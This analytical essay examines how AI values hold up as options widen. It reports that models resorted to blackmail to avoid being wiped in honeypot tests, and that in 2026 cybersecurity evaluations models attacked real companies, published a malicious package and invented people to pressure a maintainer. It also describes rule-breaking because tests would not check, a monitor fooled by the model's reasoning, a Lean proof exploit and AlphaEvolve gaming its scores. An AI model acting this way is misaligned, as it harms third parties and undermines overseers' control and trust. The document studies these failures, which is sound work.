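One reason to expect conflict at the extremes, according to Arbital, is that the highest value of a function often lies at the edge of what is possible. Suppose a delivery company scores rounds by parcels per hour, and drivers can spend between zero and five minutes at each door. If drivers have to get a signature, which takes a minute, the best-scoring round is brisk and acceptable. If a new planner can also drop the signature, the best-scoring round has drivers throwing parcels from the window. Each second saved raises the score by about as much as the one before, but as the time at the door approaches zero,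 the customer starts to lose something important.

Before relying on the planner, the company could test for this by having it choose the best of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 simulated rounds and asking dispatchers to rate each winner. If the ratings level off or fall while the score keeps rising, the wider search has started to find flaws in the score. This test works only for plans the planner can already propose. In Arbital's example, testing would not have revealed the heroin plan before the AI learned that heroin exists.

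### Turner on which plans come to mind

All of this assumes a system that searches its options for the one that scores highest. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that people don't think that way and that AIs don't have to either. In his account, a value is an influence on decisions that develops through experience and becomes active in certain situations. It helps determine which plans a person thinks of in the first place.

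He illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school and could give him either a desire to do whatever she would judge to be hard work or a desire to work hard. A brilliant boy with the first desire would look for ways to fool her, because a mistaken judgment would satisfy him as well as a correct one. A boy with the second would gain nothing by fooling her. He might walk away from his friends before class because he notices that their talk about a video game will distract him later, without comparing every possible way to spend the morning.

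Turner concludes that an agent's values don't have to withstand a search for their flaws, because the agent isn't searching for any. The values can also be imperfect, just as someone who loves candy would still love it after losing the habit of salivating at the word. An agent that wants to make diamonds, and can reflect on its own thinking, would avoid lines of thought likely to trick it, because being tricked would mean making fewer diamonds. It will sometimes overrate a plan by accident, much as a researcher in a bad mood may pass over the best project, but these mistakes are usually minor.

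The numerical model supports part of this. On average, a planner that considers five random plans chooses one with an error of about 0.8, compared with 2.7 for a planner that considers 10,000. But the chosen plan's true value is also only about 0.8. To match the true value that the wide search achieves, the planner has to think of better plans in the first place, and it must have learned which plans those are.

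Critics of Turner's argument focus on that teaching. The mother might slightly miss her target and raise a boy who values hard challenges, so he enrolls in ever harder courses and fails them. A developer who mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones during training might end up with an AI that makes pictures. Losing one habit connected with candy is harmless, but in these cases the whole value is wrong, and an intelligent agent will use its intelligence to pursue it.

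Reinforcement learning strengthens this objection. A trained planner may think of only one round when the morning's request arrives, but training has already compared thousands of rounds by parcels per hour, which is why the van swap comes to mind. The planner can use the results of that earlier search for high scores without looking for any flaw itself. Turner accepts that rewards shape what a system comes to value, so the remaining disagreement is about how often they shape it badly.

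The airline test fits his description of how values work, but it isn't very reassuring. The model's apparent sympathy for the customer probably helped determine which plan it thought of, and that plan still got around the rule.

### Carlsmith on rejecting actions

Carlsmith concedes more to the pessimists, accepting for the sake of argument that a system pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal as hard as possible would create a nearly worthless world. But he says developers should aim instead for systems that follow instructions and reject rogue actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. A system's motives for rejecting these actions could be quite strange, as long as it rejects them in the situations it actually meets.

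He compares recognizing cats in new photographs with creating the most catlike image possible. A network whose concept of a cat differs somewhat from ours can still label most photographs correctly, but the differences matter much more in an image designed to maximize that concept. Rejecting bad actions is closer to labeling photographs. An honest person rules out lies and then decides what to say on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest possible statement.

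Carlsmith also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. That might still be good enough, since two honest people can disagree about odd hypotheticals and we don't conclude that either will deceive us in the next unfamiliar situation. Even an AI that looked for the most schmonest action available would have no particular reason to take over the world.

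Suppose we add a filter of this kind to the numerical model, and it rejects 99% of the exceptional plans, missing the rest at random. The planner's chance of choosing an exceptional plan from 10,000 plans drops from 63% to 1%. The filter makes a much wider choice safe, but the risk still grows with the number of plans. If the planner considers a million plans, about 100 of them will be exceptions, one will get past the filter on average, and the chance is back to 63%.

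This is a numerical version of the nearest-unblocked-strategy worry, which Carlsmith calls perhaps the most central concern of its kind. An AI that refuses to lie may find a way to gain power without lying, and the harder it searches, the more depends on exactly what counts as a lie. A milder case could arise in the delivery company. If the planner needs the customer's agreement to leave a parcel with a neighbor, it might text the customer at five in the morning and treat silence as agreement. An overseer who judges whole plans would probably object, but only after noticing why the text is sent so early.

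Strengthening the prohibition doesn't fully solve the problem. A constraint with too little weight is overridden when the stakes are high, but Carlsmith argues that one with absolute weight could leave the AI obsessed with the tiny chance that some statement counts as a lie. He favors finite weights and would also limit the harmful options available to the system. He prefers a general motive to follow instructions over separate prohibitions because that motive also drives the system's useful work, so if it weakens in an unfamiliar situation, the system may become useless rather than dangerous.

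A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this still sets the planning against the constraints. The reader expects training to produce only an outer shell of rules around a system that mainly seeks results. Such a system might treat an operator's order to stop as another obstacle to the task. The essay doesn't refute this objection, and researchers have to measure how deeply training instills a constraint.

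Whether learned values hold is hard to measure in the cases that matter most. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which a system could succeed at rogue behavior. Whether an input is dangerous in this sense depends on what the system can do as well as on the wording of the prompt. A request to plan a delivery round is safe to send to a weak model but could be dangerous to send to one that can think up a harmful plan and carry it out. Carlsmith notes that good behavior has to extend only to the dangerous inputs a system will in fact receive. But developers can't test behavior on those inputs directly without risking the disaster they want to prevent, and as systems become more capable, fewer inputs remain safe to test.

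Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, "just by virtue of being more intelligent and having more options". Carlsmith replies that the difference from training need not be so large. Developers could bring a system to its full ability while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at that level before giving it any. They could also keep reviewing a random sample of its work after release, so the system couldn't tell reviewed cases from the rest.

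Random review would help most with frequent problems. If one answer in 10,000 contains a harmful plan and people review 1% of answers, a million answers will contain about 100 harmful plans, and the reviewers will see about one of them. They would then have to recognize it as harmful, which is harder if nobody has seen a plan like it.

### When a predictor imitates an AI author

The discussion so far has assumed that the model's values stay fixed as its options widen. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Evan Hubinger and colleagues describe a different risk, in which asking for very good work changes whose values the model expresses.

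A base model continues a text as its likely author would. If the text begins like a letter from a lawyer, the model continues as a lawyer would. If it begins as a complete solution to a problem that no human has solved, the most likely author may be an advanced AI, so the model continues as it predicts such an AI would write. If it predicts that advanced AIs deceive people, its answer may be deceptive too.

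Bayes' rule shows how quickly the likely author can change. Suppose a predictor starts with a 1% chance that an AI wrote a given mathematical paper. For a routine result that human and AI authors produce equally often, the chance stays at 1%. But suppose the paper settles a famous problem, and the predictor expects one AI paper in 100 to do that and only one human paper in 100,000. The odds become

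(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.00001) ≈ 10 to 1

so the chance of an AI author is now about 91%. A strange intermediate step could have the same effect. Because a model's output becomes part of its input, a line that no human would have written is evidence about the author of the next line. A familiar prompt could therefore lead to unfamiliar conduct by way of an unfamiliar proof.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking only for work that capable people could plausibly have produced. This would reduce the risk, but with a drawback similar to the pessimistic imitator's, since it gives up the superhuman results that make the model most valuable.

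The argument applies most directly to a base model. Later training gives a model a fairly stable character as an assistant, which may persist however good its work becomes. Inferring that the author is an AI is also less alarming if that AI is helpful, and recent training text contains many ordinary, helpful answers by AI models. Claude still worked like a careful researcher when its mathematics went beyond the literature. However, its early doubts suggest that some of a trained model's expectations about itself may come from what people have written about AIs.

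### How far trained values carried in 2026

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence from Anthropic's investigation into why earlier Claude models had sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests. The investigation used staged scenarios, or honeypots, that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, an AI about to be wiped finds emails revealing that someone involved in the wipe is having an affair. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good conduct had consisted of chats without tool use. The researchers concluded that when the model had to act in an unfamiliar kind of situation, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in such stories.

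Two results support that explanation. In a test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on fictional stories about admirable AIs reduced misconduct, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or other honeypots. So a model's expectations about AI characters can affect its conduct, as the argument about inferred authors requires. But the situation in the prompt triggered the misconduct in these experiments, which did not vary how far the model's own work exceeded human ability.

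Kutasov and colleagues then compared several ways to train better behavior into Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22% of trials across three kinds of honeypot.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusing similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusing them with ethical reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
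| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last row is the most encouraging. In the advice training, a person faced the dilemma and the model only had to reply thoughtfully, yet the model behaved better when it faced a temptation of its own and could act on it. It also did best on a broader assessment of misconduct. The quality of the replies was crucial, since misconduct went back up to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote them to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing the character and values Claude should have.

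Training against the test itself worked more like the patches in Arbital's story. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, so a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem solved. But in situations far from its honeypot training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

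In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about good AIs together cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The constitution documents' benefits survived later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating. In the delivery example, good values instilled early could still weaken during months of training to deliver more parcels per hour. Li and colleagues also report that documents discussing a model's specification substantially reduced misconduct of this kind.

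A sample of the model's reasoning bears on the dispute between Turner and Carlsmith. After the advice training, the model listed five options in the blackmail scenario, and the first was to blackmail Kyle. It rejected this as a betrayal of basic ethical principles and chose to comply with the shutdown. Good values didn't keep the harmful plan from coming to mind, but the model rejected it on inspection, much as Carlsmith hopes. This is a single example, and the emails practically suggest the plan. The results show values carrying over to a new kind of situation, but their main limitation for the wider-options argument is that the harmful option is easy to recognize. A model that invents its own method may not see what is wrong with it.

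Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, gave a less hopeful general assessment. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carried over much better than others, and with OpenAI's finding that the effect of documents about aligned AI faded on tests further from the training material. Lindsey's judgment carries weight because his team investigates the causes of misconduct in Anthropic's models, but he doesn't say how often training fails to carry over, or whether it fails more often when a model uses a new method than when it faces a new situation.

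It may also become harder to tell why a model didn't carry out a harmful plan. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The blackmail transcript showed that the model had considered a harmful plan and turned it down. If a future model complies with the shutdown, its written reasoning may not show whether it rejected blackmail or never thought of it. We would expect the model to behave differently in these two cases once it has more options.

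## Unforeseen methods in assigned tasks

The blackmail tests presented the model with a harmful plan. In 2026, several models came up with harmful plans of their own during routine assignments, and some of those plans affected real companies and people.

The assignments were cybersecurity tests. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a practice computer to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. Developers run these tests to learn how much damage a model could do if misused, so they switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

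### What the models did

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, covering seven runs, in which Claude models broke into real systems. One outside partner had built all the tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. No prompt specified which systems the model could attack.

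In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5's task was to hack a fictional company. It decided to publish a harmful software package that the company would install, and spent most of the session trying to get an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It got the account and published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that check new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a real company's database.

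In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it came across a real company with nearly the same name, attacked it and deleted a user's account. The same company was also attacked in three other runs of the test. In another test, an internal research model's target machine was shut down after 24 hours. The model went looking for the machine and broke into an unrelated organization's system, but stopped when it recognized that the organization was a real company.

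In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried seven more times, and meanwhile broke into somebody else's machine.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, allowed internet access in its tests so that models could download tools. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

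Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated sent one another over 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they were trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

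People sometimes admire unforeseen methods. Number theorists praised Claude's August result on the zeta function, which came after a long series of failed attempts, and Anthropic called the airline loophole insightful even though the test scored it as a failure. Nobody defended what the models did in the cybersecurity tests.

### Anthropic's changing explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulations. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to this explanation: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September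 assessment examines both in detail. In it, Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said about them.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the four incidents as a problem with one supplier's tests rather than four separate model failures. The supplier's error explains how the models reached the internet, but not what they did there. It also doesn't explain the AISI case, where the evaluators provided internet access on purpose.

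### Mistaken belief and recklessness

To find out what caused the behavior, Anthropic edited what the models had just seen or been told at chosen points in the transcripts, then restarted them from those points.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | Acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as it did without them |
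| Mythos 5 | Stated outright that the host was on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | Reminded it of the task's limits just before its next step | Stopped 90% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | Engaged the real system 67% of the time, compared with 69% before |
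| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | Engaged it 23% of the time, mostly just reading |
| Internal research model | Offered a penalty-free way to quit, soon after it lost its target | Always quit within four turns |

Mistaken beliefs clearly affected what the models did. Opus 4.7 knew the company was real but assumed the organizers had arranged for it to take part, and it usually held back when something contradicted that assumption. Even Mythos 5 gave up its original route when the evidence was unmistakable.

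But Mythos 5's mistake was not innocent. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, and then it talked itself into believing that the internet was simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence in isolation, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly concluded in its reasoning that the systems were real for only about 1% of its actions.

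Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, it said they might in about 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, that share had fallen to nearly zero, even though the model had been collecting evidence all along that the internet it was using was real. The model's belief that its actions wouldn't affect real systems seems to have resulted partly from the plan.

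In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI recreated the open-source incident in a simulation and found an even wider gap between what the model said and what it did. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

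So recklessness explains more than mistaken belief does, at least for Mythos 5, and it also occurs outside hacking. Anthropic gave models ordinary software and data-engineering tasks that they could complete only by crossing the boundary of their test environment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%, compared with 15% for Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Mythos 5.1.

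Anthropic thinks its own training decisions contributed. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, which rewarded the model only if it accepted failure. It released a version trained without these tasks, because employees found that version more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a model from a shared midpoint with more of these tasks. That model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

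### Whether the novelty of the plan was to blame

A third possible explanation is that the models' values failed because their plans were unlike anything in training. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model condemned an attack when asked about it but carried it out in the course of its work. A pessimist would predict this result, but it may have another cause. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they did not test this, and a task can be long and difficult even when the method is old.

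The plans don't seem to have been very original. According to Anthropic's July report, the models used basic techniques. Anthropic isn't sure whether publishing a package was the intended solution to Mythos 5's exercise, but calls it plausible. If it was, the designers foresaw the method and missed only that the package would reach the real PyPI.

UK AISI calls the behavior in its tests novel and says it had never before observed a model attempting social engineering against real people. Although new relative to what evaluators had seen models do, the behavior is familiar from human text, because people have long used false identities to win a stranger's trust.

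Models also make excuses for ordinary shortcuts. Anthropic's classifiers flagged between 1.7% and 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes for mild forms of biased reasoning. The most common form, found in about 42% of the flagged episodes, was deciding that it could break an instruction because the tests wouldn't check. Students and contractors have long reasoned the same way. Anthropic also reports that Claude Fable 5 rationalized price-fixing, another familiar practice, in a simulated business, although it had earlier described it as unethical.

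A simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident provides more direct evidence. Anthropic made the necessary steps easy and let the models find notes in which other agents had explained them. None of its production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to be more willing to cheat for reward did so in 38% of runs. All the models could read about the same method instead of inventing it, so the difference must have come from training.

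The evidence better supports a weaker version of the novelty explanation. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and by the end the model was reading mostly its own work and the results of that work. Three turns of continued activity cut the effect of a reminder from 90% to 40%. When the test software condensed Mythos 5's history for the second time, the model's acknowledgment of possible harm rose from near zero to about 40%, though the first condensation had no such effect. A model's own output can therefore weaken limits that it would otherwise respect. It is still unknown whether the output must be original to have this effect, or only long and committed to one course.

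### What the reported cases can tell us

We know about these runs because the models attacked real systems or people. There would rarely be a public report of a run in which a model found a harmless unforeseen method, or dropped one after seeing that it would hurt someone.

The published rates depend heavily on the denominator. Anthropic's first review found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but most of those runs may never have offered both a connection and a reason to use it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine of 43 runs, or 21%, for Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Those nine were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts left by earlier ones. In a simulation that Anthropic designed to provoke this conduct, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. In each of those harmful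 runs, it had first reasoned, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake, so the figure is hard to apply to real systems.

Searches can also miss cases. Anthropic's first review overlooked the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found nothing else as severe. However, one of its automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed. A search that relies on similar judgments would tend to miss the cases where the model's reasoning most persuasively justifies its actions.

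Anthropic's assessment measures how often models acted, not how improbable their plans were under any reference distribution, so the reports can't show whether unusual plans go wrong more often than ordinary ones.

### Separating novelty from task pressure

Nearly all of these cases involved task pressure. The models had lost their target, failed for hours or received a task with no permitted solution. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the model to believe it could succeed only by exceeding the task's limits. But UK AISI says the faulty prompt explains only part of the behavior, because a model sometimes acted the same way when it had the instructions it needed.

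An experiment could vary pressure and novelty separately. Researchers would write several hundred assignments, each with a harmful shortcut, and half would also have a permitted method that works. In half of each group, the shortcut would appear often in the base model's samples for that assignment, and in the other half it would appear in fewer than one in 1,000. If models took far more shortcuts when no permitted method worked, and took common and rare ones equally often, pressure would be the cause. If they took rare shortcuts more often than common ones even when a permitted method worked, novelty would matter too. Distinguishing a rate of 20% from one of 30% would take about 300 runs in each of the four groups.

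The shortcuts would also have to be equally easy to recognize as harmful. The researchers could check this by describing each shortcut to a separate copy of the model and asking whether the shortcut would hurt anyone. Without this step, they couldn't tell whether a model that used an unfamiliar plan had missed the harm or had recognized it and gone ahead anyway.

Models seldom find rare shortcuts without help, and when they do, it may be because they were unusually persistent in that run. In half the runs, the researchers could leave a note describing the shortcut among the working files. Comparing these runs with the rest would show whether a model is more willing to carry out a plan it invented than one it read. The researchers should also vary how long the model works before the shortcut becomes available, because a model that has worked longer may be more inclined to keep going, which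 could be mistaken for an effect of novelty.

AISI's researchers have already built 100 simulated scenarios and run eight models on them, but every scenario tests for the same kind of attack. A practical first step would be to add other kinds, including some outside cybersecurity. For instance, a delivery planner that has fallen behind schedule could mark parcels as delivered before they arrive, which is a known trick, or impose on customers in a way no dispatcher has thought of.

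## Exact checks applied to unprecedented results

Success in the cybersecurity tests was easy to check because a scoring program only has to compare the flag a model submits with the one the designers hid. This works equally well for a textbook attack and for one that nobody has thought of before. But the comparison gives the same result whether the model stayed inside the exercise or broke into a real company along the way. Similarly, a computer can check a mathematical proof that uses a new method, but the check doesn't show whether the model broke any rules while producing it.

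### How a proof checker works

The proof checker Lean is built around a small program called the kernel, which, according to Lean's documentation, does nothing except check proofs. People and AI models usually write proofs with tactics, which are commands that find or fill in steps. Each tactic has to produce a proof in the kernel's language for the kernel to check, so a bug in a tactic can't get an invalid proof accepted.

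In that language, a theorem's statement specifies what counts as a proof of it, and the kernel checks whether a proposed proof meets that specification. For example, a proof that the square of every even number is even is a function that takes a number n and a whole number k such that n = 2k, and returns a whole number m such that n² = 2m. The function returns 2k² as m, and the kernel confirms that (2k)² = 2(2k²) follows from the rules of arithmetic.

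None of these rules depends on how often people have used a step. Even if a proof is extremely improbable under every reference distribution, the kernel will check it the same way it checks this one.

### What people still have to trust

Lean can check that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one people meant. Suppose a theorem assumes that a is greater than b, b is greater than c, and c is greater than a. No such numbers exist, so any claim about them is true, and Lean will accept a short, valid proof of it. Rute (2025) warned on a Lean forum that inconsistent assumptions like these can make AI-written proofs look believable, though such cases had been rare. A commenter on the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) thought a wrongly encoded statement was a more likely cause of failure than a bug in Lean.

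How much of a formal proof people have to read depends on its statement, not its length. In August 2026 Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The proof has about 13 million lines, but according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote only the one line that states the goal. To know what Claude proved, a reader needs that line and the definitions it uses, such as those of whole numbers and powers. A wrong definition of an advanced object elsewhere in the proof could not make the theorem false, because Lean's kernel still checked that the final line follows.

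The axioms matter too, because the kernel accepts them without proof. Most work in Lean relies on three standard ones. A command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and any unfinished steps appear there as an axiom called sorryAx.

Lean's reference manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks. It recommends the strictest for proofs that may be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

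| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem |
| List of axioms | Exposes unfinished steps in earlier results and any extra axioms |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches some ways of bypassing it |
| Comparator with several kernels | Catches altered statements, malicious code and bugs that only some of the kernels have |

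To use comparator, a trusted person first writes a file containing the theorem's statement without a proof. The tool then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment and checks that its statement and definitions match the trusted ones and that it uses only permitted axioms. Anthropic reports that a comparator matched Claude's statement of Fermat's theorem with the one in Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

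### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits described a far shorter "proof" in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. The company's researchers found the underlying bug while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review.

Lean can evaluate an expression in two ways. Ordinary evaluation follows the expression's logical definition, and the kernel can check the result. Native evaluation runs compiled code, which can be much faster, and adds the result as an axiom. The two methods disagreed about a function that extracts part of a string of text. If a user asked for one byte at an astronomically high position, the logical definition gave an empty string, while the compiled code returned the entire original string. The false proof used this disagreement in three steps:

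1. Ordinary evaluation shows that the extracted text is empty.
2. Native evaluation shows that the same extracted text is "a truly marvelous proof".
3. An empty string therefore equals a string that isn't empty, which is a contradiction.

Anything follows from a contradiction. If a statement P is true, then "P or Fermat's Last Theorem" is also true. If P is false as well, then Fermat's Last Theorem must be true. The same argument would also prove that the theorem is false.

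Lean's editor displayed its usual blue check marks, and the kernel correctly derived what followed from the false axiom it was given. The problem was visible in the list of axioms, which contained a fourth entry, labeled native_decide, alongside the three standard ones. Comparator would reject the proof if set to permit only the standard axioms. Independent checkers also couldn't confirm the second step, because they don't have access to Lean's compiler. Claude's genuine proof depends only on the three standard axioms.

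Lean's developers fixed a related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and the mismatch itself within five days. They had seen this kind of bug before. In May 2025, Rute and Voss (2025) discussed a similar contradiction involving a function that measures computing effort. Anyone who permits native evaluation trusts that every compiled replacement matches its logical definition, and more mismatches may be found.

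### When the kernel is wrong

The kernel has had bugs of its own, and some are harder to detect. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, somebody published a supposed disproof in Lean. According to Openwall (2026), both the Lean kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language, accepted it. Three days later, a user traced the supposed disproof to a kernel bug.

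Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), a vulnerability record, describes how a flaw in the kernel's handling of certain data types led to a contradiction that used no axioms, so the list of axioms would not have helped this time. Release notes from Lean (2026) add that the bug could get past comparator. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a separate one in nanoda.

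If three checkers each had a one-in-1,000 chance of accepting a particular false proof, and their errors were independent, the chance of all three accepting it would be one in a billion. That estimate is reasonable for accidental mistakes, but much too optimistic if someone is searching for a false proof that all three will accept, or if the checkers share a bug. According to Lean's notes on a later fix, both the main kernel and nanoda accepted a bogus proof. The developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, did not have the bug.

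Using more checkers still makes an attack harder. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes how writing a checker in Lean itself makes it possible to prove theorems about the checker, and proves parts of the kernel correct this way. The Lean Kernel Arena tests competing checkers on invalid proofs they should reject as well as valid ones they should accept. When someone finds an exploit, developers can add it to such a test suite and run it against every later version.

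Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, responded to the Collatz case by saying that AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs". He was describing their ability, so his statement is compatible with Joachim Breitner's remark that he had not seen an AI agent try this without being asked. But training that rewards a model whenever a checker accepts its proof would also reward a successful exploit, so it should use the strictest checks available, even if the model has never tried to cheat.

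### Tests, simulations and scores

A proof about all whole numbers covers every case, but most automatic checks cover less. A software test covers only the inputs somebody chose. If a program fails on one input in 10,000, it has about a 98% chance of passing 200 randomly chosen tests. A simulation can calculate delivery times exactly for its own streets and customers, but the real ones may differ. A numerical score may contain rounding errors, or may be calculated from a few points on a curve and miss what happens between them.

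These checks are most useful when a good answer is hard to find but easy to recognize. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) calls this the generator–verifier gap and presents a set of difficult mathematical problems whose answers ordinary programs can check. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that this way of doing science is limited to fields that have a reliable evaluator.

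### How AlphaEvolve exploited its scores

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve shows what can happen when a strong search is paired with an imprecise check. It uses a language model to write variations on the better programs in a collection, runs the new programs and keeps those with high scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution on 23, equaled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

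The team also reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve found loopholes in the scoring instead of real solutions. In the first problem they tried, it had to find a function with certain properties, and the score was based on numerical estimates of integrals. AlphaEvolve always proposed a very irregular function that exploited these estimates and received an impossibly high score. The team would now restrict the search to simple step functions, an approach that improved the previous records on several related problems.

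Another problem was to find the smallest possible share of triples of points that form triangles in a network where a given share of all pairs are joined by lines. AlphaEvolve proposed 100 networks. The scoring program plotted each one, connected the plotted points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. AlphaEvolve achieved a smaller area than the known optimum.

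The error came from the straight lines. When half of all pairs are joined, a network can have no triangles. When two-thirds are joined, at least 22.2% of triples must form triangles. Halfway between, a straight line gives 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9% because the real curve bulges upward. AlphaEvolve had chosen its networks so that the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible. The team replaced the lines with limits that they could prove. With these two networks alone, the new method gives only a weak upper limit of 22.2% for the halfway minimum. Adding networks improves this estimate, which can never fall below the true minimum. After the change, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

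Calling this "cheating" is slightly unfair, because the team deliberately gave AlphaEvolve no description of the problem, only the task of producing 100 lists of numbers with a good score.

In a problem about infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another, rounding errors could make nearly parallel cylinders falsely appear to touch, so the team required every contact to occur inside a cube 100 units wide. For a problem about moving the largest possible solid through a corridor with two turns, they divided the solid into tiny cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. They estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's best solid at 1.84 but could guarantee only 1.81.

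After the triangle and corridor repairs, the remaining errors can only make a solution look worse than it is, so a search for high scores cannot exploit them. Exact checks are often slow, however. On one problem, the team compared a fast verifier that used rounded numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. A sensible compromise is to search with the fast check and confirm the highest-scoring solutions with the exact one.

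The team recognized the triangle exploit because mathematicians already knew the best possible answer. An unprecedented result usually has no such benchmark, and a surprising score can come from a human oversight rather than a flaw in the system. In a problem about polynomials, AlphaEvolve could not rule out as many cases as the team expected, because the team had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions. They proposed two new inequalities based on AlphaEvolve's results, and another mathematician later proved both.

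### Meeting a criterion and being acceptable

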